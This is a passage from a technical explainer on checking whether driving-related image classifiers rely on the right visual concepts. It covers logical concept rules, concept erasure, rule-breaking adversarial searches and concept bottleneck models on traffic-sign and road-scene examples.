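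The decisive map is an estimate. *C-DFF* acknowledges that the map can vary with the settings and random seed, and that errors by the segmentation model can distort the result. The search also changes pixels directly and doesn't have to produce a realistic scene, so some of what it marks may be closer to an adversarial example than to evidence a person would recognise. Engineers can use the map to decide which concepts to examine in the paired-image tests, which use edits chosen in advance.

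#### How area changes the verdict

Total mass and mass per cell can rank two concepts differently, as with the sky and the billboard earlier, and the choice can decide whether a classifier passes. In this invented example, a road-condition classifier uses evidence from the road and from a billboard:

| | Road | Billboard |
|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | 100 | 4 |
| Decisive mass per cell | 0.02 | 0.20 |
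| Total decisive mass | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The classifier passes if influence is measured by total mass, because the road has 2.5 times the influence of the billboard, but it fails if influence is measured by mass per cell, because the billboard then has 10 times the influence of the road. Mass per cell also depends on distance. If the car drives closer until the billboard covers 16 cells, the billboard's mass per cell falls from 0.20 to 0.05 even though its total mass stays at 0.8.

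Editing the image can help decide between the two. Removing the billboard removes all 4 cells at once, so the change in the output corresponds more closely to the total. If the answer and the lead barely change, the high value per cell matters little in practice. If the answer flips, the classifier has a problem even though the road has the greater total mass.

The grid can also be too coarse for small objects. The KITTI images are 1,248 by 376 pixels, so each cell covers 78 by 23.5 pixels. A distant sign can be smaller than that, and its evidence may then count towards the building or sky around it. The 19 concepts come from a standard list for street scenes that doesn't include advertising. To use this method for billboards, an engineer has to add that concept and a segmentation model that can recognise it. Otherwise, the billboard's influence will probably appear under "building".

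## Writing the requirement as a logical rule and trying to break it

An influence score summarizes many images in one number, so the score can be good even if a billboard determines the classifier's output in a few of them. A logical rule must hold for every image in a stated set, so a single image that breaks it shows that the classifier fails the requirement. Engineers can search for such an image instead of waiting for one to turn up in a test set.

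### Two requirements as rules

The requirement for the traffic-sign classifier lists the octagon and the word STOP among the concepts that should decide the answer "stop". With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ⇒ for "implies", it becomes:

- octagon ∧ STOP ⇒ stop
- ¬octagon ∧ ¬STOP ⇒ ¬stop

The classifier must return "stop" if the octagon and STOP concepts are both present, and must not return it if both are absent. If snow may cover one of them, the developer can add the rule octagon ∨ STOP ⇒ stop, where ∨ means "or".

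For the road-condition classifier, surface reflection should count for more than billboards and shadows:

- wet ⇒ (reflection > billboard) ∧ (reflection > shadow)

Here > means "is more strongly present than", a phrase that still needs a definition. The reverse rule, reflection ⇒ wet, would be wrong because dry asphalt can shine under a low sun.

An implication fails only if its left side is true and its right side is false, so a classifier that never returns "wet" satisfies the wet-road rule on every image. Engineers should therefore always report how many images made the left side true.

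### Con<sub>spec</sub>, a language for concept rules

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a language for such rules called Con<sub>spec</sub>. It has two basic statements about an image x, which engineers combine with "and", "or" and "not":

- predict(x, c) means that the classifier returns class c.
- >(x, con<sub>1</sub>, con<sub>2</sub>) means that concept con<sub>1</sub> is more strongly present in x than con<sub>2</sub>.

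The language defines a concept as present, written hasCon(x, con), if it is stronger than every other concept on a list. The list usually contains only concepts irrelevant to the image, so "reflection is present" might mean only that reflection is stronger than fur, wings and ears. A longer list makes the statement harder to satisfy, so the requirement should include the list.

To measure strength, Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and their captions. Its image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space, where a photograph and a fitting caption point in similar directions. For each concept, they write several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average their vectors. This gives a direction q for the concept without labelled images, whereas a concept activation vector needs examples.

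The classifier under test has its own activations, which CLIP cannot interpret directly. Mangal and colleagues therefore train a map from the activations w of the classifier's next-to-last layer to CLIP's space:

z = Mw + d.

They choose the matrix M and the vector d to minimise the average squared distance between z and the vector CLIP's encoder produces for the same image. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between z and q.

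A solver can now check a rule such as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears by looking for a counterexample. It searches for activations w that meet three conditions:

- Each activation w<sub>i</sub> lies between a lower limit l<sub>i</sub> and an upper limit u<sub>i</sub>. Together, these limits form a box.
- The score for "truck" is at least as high as that of every other class.
- "Ears" is stronger than "wheels" by a margin ε, that is, z · q<sub>ears</sub>/‖q<sub>ears</sub>‖ > ε + z · q<sub>wheels</sub>/‖q<sub>wheels</sub>‖.

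Cosine similarity would also divide both sides of the last condition by the length of z, but this cancels out. Since the classifier's final step is a single linear layer, all the conditions are linear, and the solver takes at most a few seconds per rule. The solver maximizes ε to find the worst violation. If no solution exists, the rule holds everywhere in the box.

#### What the solver found

Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 classifier on RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 everyday photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. The classifier was 96.7% accurate. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had 6 relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons such as wheels > wings. The ten classes had 522 comparisons in total.

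They then checked whether the strengths made sense by counting how often test images of a class satisfied its comparisons. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving text. This exception is a problem for a stop-sign rule, which depends on text.

This check is also weaker than it looks. Captions about trucks often mention wheels, so CLIP might give "wheels" a high strength in every picture of a truck, even when the wheels are hidden, and the comparisons would still come out right. A better test would use trucks with and without visible wheels, and RIVAL10 has the attribute labels for it.

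For the proofs, the researchers kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images. They started with the smallest box containing the activations of all images that the network classified as trucks. In that box, rectangular > patterned came closest to holding, while wheels > colored eyes had a large violation. Leaving out misclassified images reduced the violation for every rule. Mangal and colleagues expected this because a network should follow the rules more often when it is right. But the box for the remaining images also lies inside the original one, so the worst violation could not have grown.

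Splitting the images by patterns of neuron activity gave 11 smaller boxes for trucks and 10 for cars, with smaller violations overall. Every rule held in three of these boxes, but each of those three contained only one valid input, so a proof there shows no more than a test of one image would. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to points in the box that don't match any real photograph.

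### What a proof covers

A proof can hold because of the classifier or merely because of the box. Suppose a simplified road-condition classifier has two activations, r for reflection and b for billboard, and the rule is wet ⇒ r > b:

| Classifier returns "wet" when | Box | Does the rule hold? | Is r > b throughout the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + b ≥ 1 | r from 0 to 1, b from 0 to 1 | No (r = 0, b = 1) | No |
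| r + b ≥ 1 | r from 0.6 to 1, b from 0 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| r ≥ 0.6 | r from 0 to 1, b from 0 to 0.5 | Yes | No (r = 0, b = 0.5) |

In the middle row, reflection is stronger than the billboard at every point, so the rule would hold for any classifier, even one that uses only the billboard. In the bottom row, the rule holds because the classifier doesn't return "wet" when reflection is weak, so the proof is evidence about the classifier. Engineers can tell these cases apart by rerunning the solver without the condition on the classifier's answer. If it still finds no counterexample, the rule holds because of which images are in the box, and the proof doesn't show how the classifier uses them.

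Even a useful proof is sound only relative to the way concepts are measured, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. To apply it to a wet road, an engineer also has to show that CLIP's direction for "wet asphalt" corresponds to wet asphalt, that the map from the classifier to CLIP preserves it, and that the box contains the activations of images the car will encounter. A solver cannot prove these points, so the engineer has to test them on labelled images, with the usual sampling error.

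The map is approximate, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. In one case, ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the photograph, but classified ResNet18's mapped activations as a ship. Mangal and colleagues present this as evidence that the two spaces do not match fully. It is also somewhat reassuring for a check of ResNet18, because the map preserved the classifier's mistake.

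Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object that CLIP can be imprecise about terms with small visual differences, such as "circle" and "octagon", which a sign classifier needs to distinguish. They add that simple shapes may be most visible in earlier layers and fade before the layer that Con<sub>spec</sub> examines. For traffic signs, these objections seem strong enough that an assessor should not accept CLIP's measurements without testing them on sign images.

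Later work in this line of research focuses more on debugging and monitoring. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs*, summarise concept strengths over many images in semantic heatmaps. Comparing the heatmaps for correct and incorrect answers helps to locate a fault in the network. At runtime, they compare a new image's heatmap with both and flag images that resemble past errors. *Fighting AI with AI* (November 2025) proposes SemaLens, which uses vision-language models to test and monitor perception networks through named concepts. Monitoring is easier than proof because it only has to cover the current camera image, but it depends just as much on how well the vision-language model recognises the concepts.

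### The smallest sets of concepts that keep or change an answer

Con<sub>spec</sub> compares concepts without removing any. In concept erasure, engineers remove a concept from the activations and let the rest of the network compute its answer again. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, apply this to sets of concepts and define two kinds of explanation for an answer:

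- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that suffices for the answer. If engineers erase every other concept on the list, the answer stays the same.
- A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer, even though all the other concepts remain.

Both must be minimal, meaning that the set no longer works if any member is left out. One image can have several such sets, of different sizes.

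#### A worked example

Suppose a lighting classifier gives a photograph 2 points towards "night" for a dark sky, 1 for shadows cast by a lamp, 1 for headlights and 3 for a lit billboard. It returns "night" if the total is at least 3 and "day" otherwise. Suppose also that a photograph taken at night contains all four concepts.

The search for abductive explanations starts with single concepts. Only the billboard reaches 3 points alone, so no larger set that includes it can be minimal. Among the other concepts, the sky and shadows together have 3 points, as do the sky and headlights, but shadows and headlights together have only 2.

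For the contrastive explanations, the classifier starts with all 7 points, so an erasure must remove at least 5. Erasing the billboard and sky removes 5. Erasing the billboard and shadows removes only 4, but erasing the headlights as well removes the fifth. If the billboard stays, at least 3 points remain, which is too many.

| Sets that suffice for "night" | Sets whose erasure changes "night" to "day" |
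|---|---|
| Billboard | Billboard, sky |
| Sky, shadows | Billboard, shadows, headlights |
| Sky, headlights | |

Each set on the right shares a concept with every set on the left, because changing the answer requires changing at least one concept in every set that suffices for it. One of Canizales and colleagues' search algorithms uses this relationship to find both kinds of explanation together.

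Erasing only the billboard leaves 4 points, so the answer stays "night", but the table shows that the billboard alone could have produced that answer. The table also shows why the classifier wrongly returns "day" on the unlit country road, where a dark sky gives only 2 points.

A developer can turn this into two rules:

- Incidental concepts alone never suffice for an answer.
- Erasing incidental concepts never changes an answer.

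On this photograph, the classifier satisfies the erasure rule but breaks the sufficiency rule. A requirement that billboards "shall not change" the answer should include both rules.

The example is easy because each concept only adds points. Canizales and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call monotonicity, that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original one. This lets them test whether a set of concepts suffices by erasing all the others once. Without the assumption, testing a set of 2 concepts from a list of 300 would require 2<sup>298</sup> checks, one for each combination of the others. They report evidence for the assumption in their models, but it needs to be tested separately for a road classifier. For instance, restoring a bright billboard to a dim daytime scene might move the answer from "day" to "night".

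#### Removing a concept without damaging the rest

Canizales and colleagues compare three ways to erase a concept:

- Their own method, Ortho, sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero and preserves the strength of the others.
- SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the unwanted ones.
- LEACE transforms the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept any more. It learns this transformation from examples.

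Ortho has an exact formula. If z is the original vector, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and t lists the desired strengths (zero for erased concepts), the new vector is

r = z − CG<sup>+</sup>(C<sup>T</sup>z − t), where G = C<sup>T</sup>C

and G<sup>+</sup> is its pseudoinverse, a form of inverse that also works when concept vectors are redundant.

Overlapping concepts can make this change very large. Let z be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the erased concept point along (1, 0). If a second concept points along (0.6, 0.8), preserving the second concept's strength gives r = (0, 6.25). If the second concept instead points along (0.99, 0.14), almost the same direction as the erased one, r becomes about (0, 25). The network has probably never processed activations like that, so its new answer is weak evidence about the missing concept. Engineers should check how far each erasure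 moves the activations, especially for pairs such as dark sky and lit billboards.

#### Results on photographs and satellite images

The study covers five models: CLIP used as a classifier, two ResNet18 networks, and two networks of the older convolutional type VGG19. The images come from RIVAL10 and from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. The concept lists have 150 to 300 entries. For each model, Canizales and colleagues chose one class that it recognised correctly and one type of mistake, and analysed up to 700 images of each.

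For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one search with Ortho found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image, but a few explanations recur often. In each of the four cases in the main results, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones. The most frequent explanations were fairly stable when the researchers split the images into two groups.

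Canizales and colleagues judged whether explanations were sensible by having the language model Gemini 3 Pro mark each concept as relevant or irrelevant. The models being explained tended towards relevant concepts, but many explanations mixed both kinds. Some of the irrelevant concepts are understandable, such as water in pictures of ships, but others are strange. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the five explanations that covered the most images for CLIP on satellite images of annual crops.

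The vector for the word "fairy" probably happens to overlap with something useful in the farmland images, since CLIP is unlikely to recognise farmland by the concept of fairies. Explaining CLIP in its own space requires no map, so an inaccurate map can't be the cause. An explanation that cites billboards could be misleading in the same way, so an engineer should confirm it with an edited photograph.

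The result also depends on the erasure method, and no method was best in every case. SPLiCE rewrites the activations before erasing anything, and this alone often changed the VGG19 networks' predictions, so the researchers dropped it for those models. LEACE was so slow that the searches found no abductive explanations with it in the main results. An assessor should choose the method before testing and confirm important findings with a second one.

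### Searching for an image that breaks the rule

Engineers can also start from a photograph and alter its pixels until the classifier breaks a rule. This requires a measure of how close the classifier is to breaking the rule. Fuzzy logic provides one by giving each statement a truth value between 0 and 1.

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, uses such rules to check networks that detect objects on the road. One example is that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. The network has no output for eyes, so she trains a linear separator on one layer's activations to detect them. She then uses the rule's truth value as a consistency score, which uncovered a substantial number of errors at runtime in her experiments.

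Suppose the detectors on a sign classifier return 0.9 for "octagon" and 0.8 for "red", while the classifier returns 0.3 for "stop". In Gödel logic, octagon ∧ red takes the smaller of its two values, 0.8, and the rule octagon ∧ red ⇒ stop has a value of 0.3. In Łukasiewicz logic, octagon ∧ red is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the rule has a value of 1 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the threshold is 0.5, the rule fails in Gödel logic but holds in Łukasiewicz logic, so the test plan has to specify both the logic and the threshold.

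An ordinary adversarial attack looks for a small image change that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Dankworth and Schwalbe proposed attacking the rule instead in a 2025 position paper, and Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues tested the idea in *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026). Their concept-based property attack can use existing search methods, such as projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly calculates which pixel changes would lower the rule's truth value, takes a small step in that direction and keeps the total change within a limit.

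An attack can break a rule without changing the classifier's label. For the rule ¬octagon ⇒ ¬stop, the attack succeeds if the octagon detector no longer finds an octagon but the classifier still returns "stop". In an ordinary attack, this image would count as a success for the classifier. The violation suggests that the classifier uses something other than the octagon, but the attack may have fooled only the detector. Someone has to look at the altered image to check. If the octagon is still plainly visible, the detector is wrong, and the image is no evidence against the classifier.

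For a rule such as octagon ∧ red ⇒ stop, the attack must suppress "stop" while the detectors still find both concepts. This excludes images that lose the label only because the network no longer represents the sign as red or octagonal. Dankworth and colleagues prove that every output that breaks the rule also counts as a success for an ordinary attack on "stop".

#### Retraining on images that break the rules

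To test whether such images help remove a shortcut, Dankworth and colleagues added a shortcut to GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. They put a small coloured square on the left of each image, with a different colour for each class, so a network could learn the colour and ignore the sign.

They then retrained the networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Some networks got images from ordinary PGD and others got images that broke the rules. A control group got images altered in the opposite direction, to satisfy the rules better. The table shows average F1 scores on the original data over five runs:

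| Network trained with coloured squares | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking attack | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Retraining helped every network that had done badly, but the rules added little. Retraining with the rule-breaking attack raised F1 by at most 0.020 over retraining with the ordinary attack. Dankworth and colleagues call the improvement significant for the larger models. Based on the reported spread between runs, only the vision transformer's gain of 0.013 is more than twice its standard error. ResNet-8's gain of 0.020 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.03.

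Retraining on the control images, which were altered in the wrong direction, removed nearly as much of the bias as retraining on images that broke the rules, so most of the improvement must come from something other than the rules. Retraining on clean images alone would show how much the attacks themselves contribute, but the results don't include that comparison.

Vision transformers retrained with the rule-based method also did worse on images from ordinary PGD attacks than those given ordinary adversarial retraining, with an F1 of 0.676 compared with 0.885. Dankworth and colleagues leave open whether rules would help more with realistic shortcuts. A lit billboard is larger and more varied than a coloured square in a fixed position, so rules could help either more or less.

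The rules may have limited the benefit. As printed, one of them requires the label "no entry" exactly when a sign is circular and white with a red border. That description also fits the speed-limit and no-overtaking signs in the same list, so a perfect classifier would break the rule on each of them. Developers should test their rules on correctly labelled concepts before applying them to a network, because any violation at that stage is a mistake in the rules or the labels.

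### When finding no violation is evidence

If a complete solver finds no counterexample, the rule holds in the whole box, with the qualifications above. A failed gradient search doesn't prove the rule, because the search may have started from the wrong photographs or stopped too early. In some fuzzy logics, a satisfied implication has a truth value of exactly 1 over a wide range. The gradient there is zero, so the search has no direction to follow even if a violation is close by.

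Engineers can test the search by training a classifier with a known fault, such as a reliance on billboards, and searching for violations of its rules in the same way. If the search finds the planted fault quickly and repeatedly, then finding no violations in the real classifier is some evidence that it follows the rules. A search that misses the planted fault provides no such evidence.

The rules also have to apply to enough images. Before retraining, ResNet-8 satisfied 92.6% of Dankworth and colleagues' rules, although its F1 score was only 0.296. They warn that unused rules can get perfect scores when the detectors find none of the required concepts. If the rule octagon ∧ STOP ⇒ stop is checked on 10,000 images but the detectors find an octagon and the word STOP in just 12, only those 12 images test the rule.

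Finally, the detectors must work on the images in question. Dankworth and colleagues trained and tested theirs on 7,227 signs they generated with random combinations of shape, colour and symbol, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs, so that a detector could not use the octagon to recognise the word "stop". On these images, the networks trained on ordinary GTSRB had almost perfect detectors for colour and shape, but the average F1 for symbols ranged from 0.22 to 0.65. The vision transformer's detector for the stop symbol had an F1 of 0.20. A stop-sign rule that uses that detector may appear to hold only because the detector misses the word.

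Retraining can make this worse because it changes the network's activations but not the detectors. In the VGG-16 networks trained with coloured squares, the average F1 for symbols fell from 0.86 to 0.01 after rule-based retraining, yet the networks satisfied 95.6% of the rules. Engineers therefore need to train new detectors after every change to the network and test them on labelled images before searching for violations again.

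## Building the classifier so that its answer passes through named concepts

A developer can build a classifier that has to use named concepts to compute its answer, whereas the finished network in a rule search computes its answer without the concept detectors. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. If the list for a lighting classifier contains sky brightness, shadows, street lamps and headlights, the part that chooses between day and night receives no value for billboards.

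### From image to concepts to answer

The model has two parts. For an image x, the concept predictor g returns one value per concept, and the label predictor f turns those values into an answer:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020 and proposed three ways to train them:

- Independent training teaches g to predict concepts from images and f to predict classes from the true concept labels. The two parts first work together after training.
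- Sequential training teaches g first. f then learns from the values that g predicts, including its mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

With joint training, errors in the answer also change the concept predictor g. If λ is small, the value named "dark sky" may describe the sky less accurately because the change helps the classifier tell day from night. In the other two methods, g never learns from the class labels.

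A roadwork sign shows how an engineer can read off each concept's contribution. The German sign is a white triangle with a red border and a construction-site symbol. Suppose f is linear, so each class score is a fixed starting value plus a weight for every concept present. Subtracting a rival's score then gives the lead of "roadwork" over that rival. The weights here are invented:

| | Lead over "yield" | Lead over "no vehicles" |
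|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3 | −4 |
| White background | 0 | 0 |
| Red border | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0 | +4 |
| Construction-site symbol | +6 | +6 |
| Total | +3 | +6 |

All three signs are white with a red border, so those concepts don't distinguish them. The triangular shape counts only against "no vehicles", which is round. If g misses the symbol, the lead over "yield" falls to −3 and the classifier returns "yield".

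If f has hidden layers, the engineer can set one concept to zero and compute the answer again. This removes only that concept, whereas erasing a concept from ordinary activations can disturb others. If there are only a few yes-or-no concepts, the engineer can also compare the answer for every combination with the logical rules in the requirement. Six concepts, for example, have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations.

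### A traffic-sign classifier with 43 concepts

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built a bottleneck for GTSRB, the German traffic-sign dataset. They had in mind a motorway assistant that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing such a sign.

They described the 43 sign classes by 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. They trained the parts sequentially and rounded each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to f, a small network with two hidden layers. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network with the same architecture as the concept predictor. The averages over 50 training runs are:

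| | Bottleneck | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% |
| F1 | 95.98% | 98.58% |

A difference of 1.72 points in accuracy means about 336 errors on the 12,630 test images instead of 119. The best bottleneck reached 98.15% and the best ordinary network 99.55%. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy partly to the rounding and think further tuning could reduce it.

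#### Do the labels follow from the concepts?

They also counted how often the label and all 43 concept values were correct for the same image.

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Every wrong label came with at least one wrong concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues treat this as evidence of internal coherence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they assigned concepts to classes rather than to individual images. Every roadwork sign therefore has the same correct list of concepts, even if a shadow hides its symbol. The label predictor f only has to learn 43 fixed patterns to avoid giving a wrong label when all the concepts are correct. The result also doesn't show which part of an image led the concept predictor g to predict a red border.

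The 57 correct labels with wrong concepts are more informative. One image shows a sign marking the end of an 80 speed limit, which has no red border. The model predicted a red border anyway, possibly because of the dark background, but still returned the correct label, so an accuracy test would have missed the fault.

#### Requirements and alarms for individual concepts

Named concepts allow more detailed requirements. Besides a minimum recall for roadwork signs, Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose a minimum recall on those signs for each of the four concepts: white, red border, triangle and construction site. They also propose rules for checking the model's predictions on the road. For each image, the model should predict exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. Predictions that break a rule raise an alarm.

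To measure how badly the model failed on an image, they count the concepts that it got wrong (the Hamming distance). Three of their examples show what the count and the rules can detect:

| Sign | Model's answer | Wrong concepts | Breaks a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | Yes, it has no main colour or shape |
| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | No |
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | No |

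The image of the ice warning was poor, and the model predicted a complete and consistent description of a different sign (blue, round, with an arrow), so the rules can't detect the error. The roadwork sign was the only one in its class that the best bottleneck misclassified, and the missing symbol was the only wrong concept. The motorway assistant needs to avoid this failure more than the other two, yet it has the lowest distance and triggers no alarm. The distance would be more useful if it weighted each concept by the harm that missing it could cause. Costa de Araujo and colleagues don't report how many of the 285 errors break a rule, which a developer would need to know before relying on these alarms.

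### One network for each concept

*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem et al., 2024), which also studies GTSRB, splits the concept predictor into separate networks, one for each concept. A simple classifier then combines their outputs. Developers can retrain a weak network without changing the others.

Heidemann and colleagues first compared the classes' concept lists, which requires no training. The yield sign, a white triangle with a red border and no symbol, differed from most warning signs by only one concept. A classifier that missed the symbol on a warning sign would therefore label it "yield", which is how the other study's bottleneck misclassified the roadwork sign.

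The list had omitted the direction of the triangle, which points down on a yield sign and up on a warning sign. Splitting "triangle" into two concepts raised the distance between yield and roadwork from 1 to 3. When the researchers introduced random errors into the concept values, accuracy on yield signs fell much less than before the split. If the module now misses the construction-site symbol, the remaining concepts fit several warning signs better than they fit "yield", so the car may still get the wrong warning but probably won't treat roadworks as a junction.

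The simplest combining step worked best. It compares the predicted concept values with each class's list and returns the closest class. Its accuracy was 97.66% with values between 0 and 1, and 96.01% with rounded values. The researchers then retrained four weak modules with images from African, Arabic and Belgian sign datasets. Average accuracy for the "attention" symbol rose from 91.05% to 95.52%, and overall class accuracy reached 97.83%. That overall gain of 0.17 points is about 21 test images, so being able to repair weak modules more easily matters more here than the gain in accuracy.

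Comparing lists works well for signs because an official catalogue defines them by shape, colour and symbol. "Night" and "wet" have no such definition. If the list for a road-condition classifier leaves out spray behind other vehicles, the omission won't show up as two classes with identical concepts, but f will lack that evidence and some wet roads will be harder to recognise.

### How other information gets through

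Concept leakage occurs when a bottleneck's concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose the "dark sky" value in a lighting classifier is 0.95 on streets with a lit billboard and 0.85 on streets without one. If f learns to answer "night" only when this value is above 0.90, its answer depends on the billboard, even though the value is named for the sky. On the unlit country road, the value is 0.85 and the answer is "day", although a report would list "dark sky" as present.

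According to Costa de Araujo and colleagues, Koh and colleagues got the best performance from unrounded values, and later studies found that such values leak. One repair adds hidden variables for the information that the named concepts don't cover, but this makes the model harder to interpret. A simpler repair is to round the values. In the example, both values become 1, so f can no longer tell the two streets apart.

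Information can still leak after rounding. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts can learn from the concept predictor's typical mistakes, such as reporting a red border that isn't there mostly on one class of sign. Independent training prevents this because f learns only from true concept labels. The modular model's closest-class rule isn't trained, so it can't learn to exploit leaks either. Its extra 1.65 points with unrounded values probably come from the modules' uncertainty, which rounding discards.

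Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) report evidence of a related problem in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*. They trained a standard bottleneck on bird photographs with 112 visual attributes, such as "has yellow belly", and set each attribute's value to zero in turn. This should change the output very little when an attribute is absent and its value is already close to zero. But attributes labelled absent accounted for 58.4% of the total change in the output. Some of this may come from wrongly detected attributes, and many small changes add up. But the model predicted 97.7% of attributes correctly, so high concept accuracy had not made the answer depend mainly on the attributes that were present.

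A bottleneck can also be too wide to limit the information that passes through it. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) predicted steering angle and following distance from 643 scores. Each score measures how well an image matches a sentence describing a traffic scene, which avoids labelling concepts by hand. The ordinary ResNet features in the comparison had only 512 values, so the concept layer was wider. The final stage also received the car's recent speed, steering and following distance directly, so some of the answer can bypass the concepts.

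On highway recordings, the average error in following distance was lower with concepts than with ResNet features (0.97 versus 3.79), but the steering error was higher (0.7 versus 0.03). Developers who want a strict bottleneck should use a short list of concepts, round the values and check that f has no other inputs.

### What triggers a concept detector

Even a bottleneck without leakage can rely on billboards. If "dark sky" was present in nearly every training image with a lit billboard, g may predict "dark sky" when it detects a bright rectangle. The label predictor then works as intended, but from a false concept value. An engineer who reads only the concept values may trust this classifier more than an ordinary one, because "dark sky" is a good reason for the label.

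The false red border on the end-of-limit sign may be a real case of this. Such faults are hard to find when concepts always occur together. In GTSRB, the octagon and the word STOP have the same label in every image, so a detector named "octagon" could respond to the word instead and get the same score. Costa de Araujo and colleagues list correlated concepts among the threats to their results and acknowledge that the concept predictor is still a black box.

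The paired-image test works here too, with the concept value as the output. An engineer switches off the billboard in the photograph and records how often the "dark sky" value changes. For signs, the engineer needs images in which shape and symbol disagree, like those that Dankworth and colleagues generated. Each concept needs its own test, so with a list of 43 concepts an engineer must examine 43 detectors instead of one classifier.

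Separate modules allow a stronger repair. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that some modules could use methods other than AI. For example, a module could measure sky brightness by averaging the values of the pixels that a segmentation model marks as sky. A billboard lower in the frame then can't affect the result unless the segmentation model mistakes it for sky or its glare spreads across the image.

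### A concept layer in a test car

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional put a concept layer into a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, so their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) explains driving decisions rather than perception labels such as "wet". Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026.

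The planner turns data from cameras and lidar, a laser range sensor, into an internal summary of the scene. CW-Net converts this summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A reward layer then uses the concept values to score possible paths. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled scenes and taught it to imitate the original planner, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's Tomov (2026) reports that CW-Net's driving capability differs from that of top driving algorithms by less than 1%.

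In one vehicle test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle.

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. The concept display showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that a separate emergency system had braked. After learning this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

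MIT News reports that the explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour more accurately. They also helped people without special training in an online study using situations from Las Vegas roads. The preprint's version of that study had 120 participants. These are good results for a tool that warns people about a car's mistakes, but they don't measure whether the planner relies on the right evidence. The cone test comes closer to measuring this because removing the cone ruled out the obvious explanation, but it doesn't show what in the scene triggered "approaching stopped vehicle".

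The evidence has other limits:

- In the preprint, the average concept accuracy was only 54%, with an F1 score of 0.31. MIT News describes the concept detection in the final version as accurate but gives no figure.
- The first of the preprint's three vehicle tests used a variant that computed concepts in parallel with the decision. Those concepts could describe what the planner was doing, but they didn't determine it.
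- The car ran an earlier, experimental planner that, Tomov writes, had notable gaps.
- MIT News places the vehicle tests on a private track, while Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

Tomov calls the explanations causally faithful because the final stage acts only on the concepts. This is true of the concept layer as a whole, but a concept shown as present may not have caused a particular decision, because the final stage also receives the values of concepts shown as absent.

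### Training concepts to have separate effects

Rountree and colleagues, who share a co-author with the CW-Net team, tested this and proposed a successor, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net). CCW-Net represents each concept as a vector of up to 16 numbers. The vector's magnitude indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can vary with the context. An absent concept's vector should have a magnitude close to zero, and a zero vector contributes nothing to the output.

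Training also penalises departures from three conditions. Let h<sub>0</sub> be the output with every concept switched off, and Δ<sub>j</sub> the change from h<sub>0</sub> when only concept j is switched on.

- Necessity: replacing an absent concept with a version that is present should not change the output.
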